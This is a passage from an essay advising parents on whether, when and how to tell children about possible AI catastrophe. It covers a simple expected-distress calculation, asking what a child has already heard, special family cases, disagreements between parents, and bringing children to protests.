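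Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boy's distress would be 5 if he heard about AI catastrophe from a classmate (*H*) and 3 if he heard about it from his mother (*T*). If the chance that he will hear about it from a classmate (*p*) is 0.2, waiting causes an average distress of 1, compared with 3 for telling him, so she should wait. If *p* is 0.9, waiting causes an average distress of 4.5, so she should tell him. The two choices are equal when *p* is *T* divided by *H*, or 0.6. If she is so frightened that hearing it from her would upset him at least as much as hearing it from a classmate, telling him first can't be the better choice, however likely he is to hear.

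This calculation assumes that once his mother has told him, he feels no distress when a classmate brings it up. The last column of the table instead adds 2 points of distress if he hears about it again at school.

| Chance he soon hears elsewhere | Expected distress if she waits | If she tells him and a second hearing is painless | If she tells him and a second hearing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
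| 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

With that one change, waiting is better in every row. Either assumption is reasonable, so a parent shouldn't base her decision on the arithmetic. It is more useful for identifying what she needs to find out, starting with how likely her son is to hear about the subject.

The formula leaves out trust and the child's claim to the truth. A 13-year-old who discovers that her father has worried about AI for years without mentioning it may feel fooled, and may not go to him with her next fear. If a 16-year-old has a right to know what his parents think, they may have a duty to tell him even if it makes him unhappy. The formula also doesn't distinguish one bad night from three bad months unless the parent adjusts the numbers. And *H* will probably change as a child grows, since news that would terrify a boy at 6 may be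 manageable at 10. That favors waiting with young children, even when they are sure to hear eventually.

### Asking what the child has heard

A parent who is unsure whether to raise the subject can start with a question. Bernard and McNall suggest, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" If the child seems happy, it is better to ask only the first half, because the second implies that something should be bothering her. PBS News recommends asking tweens how AI products work, why companies built them that way and how they make children feel. Those questions are about chatbots, but they give a child an easy chance to mention anything else she has heard.

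A parent who asks what a child has heard about AI should not reveal the possibility of catastrophe in the question. "Have you heard that AI might kill everyone?" is still unprompted disclosure. The parent could instead ask, "What do kids at school say about AI?" If an 8-year-old says that it does people's homework, his mother can talk about homework. If he says a classmate told him it will kill everybody, he has raised the subject himself, and she can answer him as she would if he had asked. If he says "nothing," she can tell him, "If you ever hear something about it that's strange or scary, you can ask me," and say no more about it.

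Some children say "nothing" when asked what they have heard, even if they have heard a lot. The UN Committee says that a child may choose not to give her views and that nobody should pressure her to, which is a sensible rule at home too. Parents can ask once, casually, and again a few months later or after the subject is in the news, but asking every week would show the child that the question isn't casual.

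Bernard and McNall wrote their advice for a newspaper, and McNall founded a company that provides character education programs to schools. They offer little evidence that their approach works, though pediatricians also advise asking first. Their suggestion to tell children that the smartest people are worried and "that's exactly why they're slowing down" also needs changing. By September 2026 several AI leaders had called for a slowdown, but calling for one isn't the same as slowing down. A parent could say "some of them want to slow down," which is just as easy to understand.

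Parents who think the danger is serious should at some point tell a 16-year-old their view, even if they ask for his and he says he hasn't thought about it.

### Children who don't fit the general rule

A 6-year-old whose mother works on AI safety is more likely than most children to hear about extinction, for example when her mother's colleagues come to dinner and talk about work. She also has a good reason to ask what her mother does all day. Her mother can say, "I help make sure computers do what people want," which is true, and she won't have to take it back when the girl is 16. Her mother can leave out extinction at least until the girl asks why computers might not do what people want, and even then it is enough to say, "Sometimes they make mistakes, and we try to catch them."

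The case for speaking first is clearest with a 12-year-old who has her own phone. She can come across a video about extinction at any time, possibly alone and late at night. Her father could ask what she has seen, and if she says she has seen nothing, he could say, "You may run into people saying AI could kill everyone. Some experts do worry about that, and others think it's nonsense. If you see something like that, come and talk to me." This takes less than a minute and makes sense even if he thinks the idea is absurd, just as parents warn children about scams they don't expect them to fall for.

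For a child with an anxiety disorder, both *T* and *H* are probably high, so the formula is little help. Her parents should usually wait unless she is very likely to hear soon. If she has a therapist, they can ask how to prepare her. Keeping quiet becomes accommodation, which can keep anxiety going, if she is already frightened and her parents start hiding newspapers, muting the television and asking relatives never to mention computers. Waiting is different if she has never heard of AI extinction, because she has no fear of it to keep going.

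Once a 14-year-old boy knows about the possibility of AI catastrophe, his 7-year-old sister is much more likely to find out, perhaps during an argument. His parents can talk to him when she isn't there and ask him not to scare her with it. They shouldn't make him promise to keep it secret, because then he would have to lie if she asked him directly. It is fairer to ask him to send her to them with any questions. They should also have an answer ready, since she may ask the same day.

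### When parents disagree

Suppose a father wants to tell his 10-year-old daughter about the danger from AI and her mother doesn't. They may disagree about how serious the danger is, or only about whether the girl can handle hearing about it. It helps to find out which, because a couple can argue for months about superintelligence when they actually disagree about how their daughter is doing, for example whether she is sleeping well.

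The parents can still tell their daughter later, but they can't take it back once they have, so they have a good reason to wait while they work out their disagreement. That doesn't justify waiting forever, because the more reluctant parent would then win every time. They could agree on an event that will settle the question, such as her getting a first phone, starting middle school or hearing something from a friend. They could also start by asking what she has heard. That would give the father a conversation, and the mother could be fairly confident that it wouldn't introduce anything frightening.

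They also need to agree on what each will say if she asks. Neither parent should have to lie to avoid a conflict. The mother can ask her husband not to bring up the subject, but she can't reasonably ask him to say that no scientist is worried. If they can't agree on anything else, a workable compromise is Mowshowitz's rule of neither raising the danger nor lying about it. Parents who live apart may not agree even on that, and each will have to accept that the girl may hear the other's version first.

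If parents disagree about whether to tell their daughter, neither should enlist her against the other. A father who tells her in private because "your mother doesn't want you to know" frightens her and makes her hide it from the person most likely to comfort her.

### Taking a child to a protest

Some parents who are afraid of AI will want to campaign against it, and may want to bring their children to protests. Bringing a child who can read amounts to telling her about the danger, because she will read the signs. A parent who thinks an 8-year-old is too young to hear about extinction should leave her at home.

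The UN Committee's guidance applies to governments, but it is useful for parents too. It says a child should be free to express "her or his own views and not the views of others," without manipulation or pressure, or to express none. The committee notes that Article 12 was not intended to give children a general political mandate, but it favors including them in public life where their perspective can help. This supports letting children join a protest if they want to, but it counts against handing a 5-year-old a sign that says "I want to grow up." She didn't think of the message, she can't judge whether it is true, and a photograph of her holding the sign may stay online for the rest of her life. Campaigners know that a small child with a sign gets attention, so parents should be wary when somebody suggests it.

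Ferracioli imagines a 9-year-old who volunteers at a soup kitchen for two hours a day. She finds it stressful but believes, like her parents, that serving others is her calling. Ferracioli doesn't think adults should treat this as a settled choice, because the girl may be trying out an identity she will soon drop, and may not realize how much playtime she is giving up. If she loved the work, it would make her childhood better. A parent can judge a young campaigner similarly. A 9-year-old who enjoys painting a banner and marching with her friends is probably fine, but if she comes home with a stomachache and says she has to go back or everyone will die, she needs her parents to tell her that this is a job for adults.

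Before a protest, parents can explain what it is about and offer a real alternative, such as an afternoon with a grandparent. They should also be willing to leave when the child wants to. A 16-year-old can decide for himself. He may want to go without his parents, or stay home because he thinks they are wrong about AI, and they should accept either choice as readily as if he had come with them.
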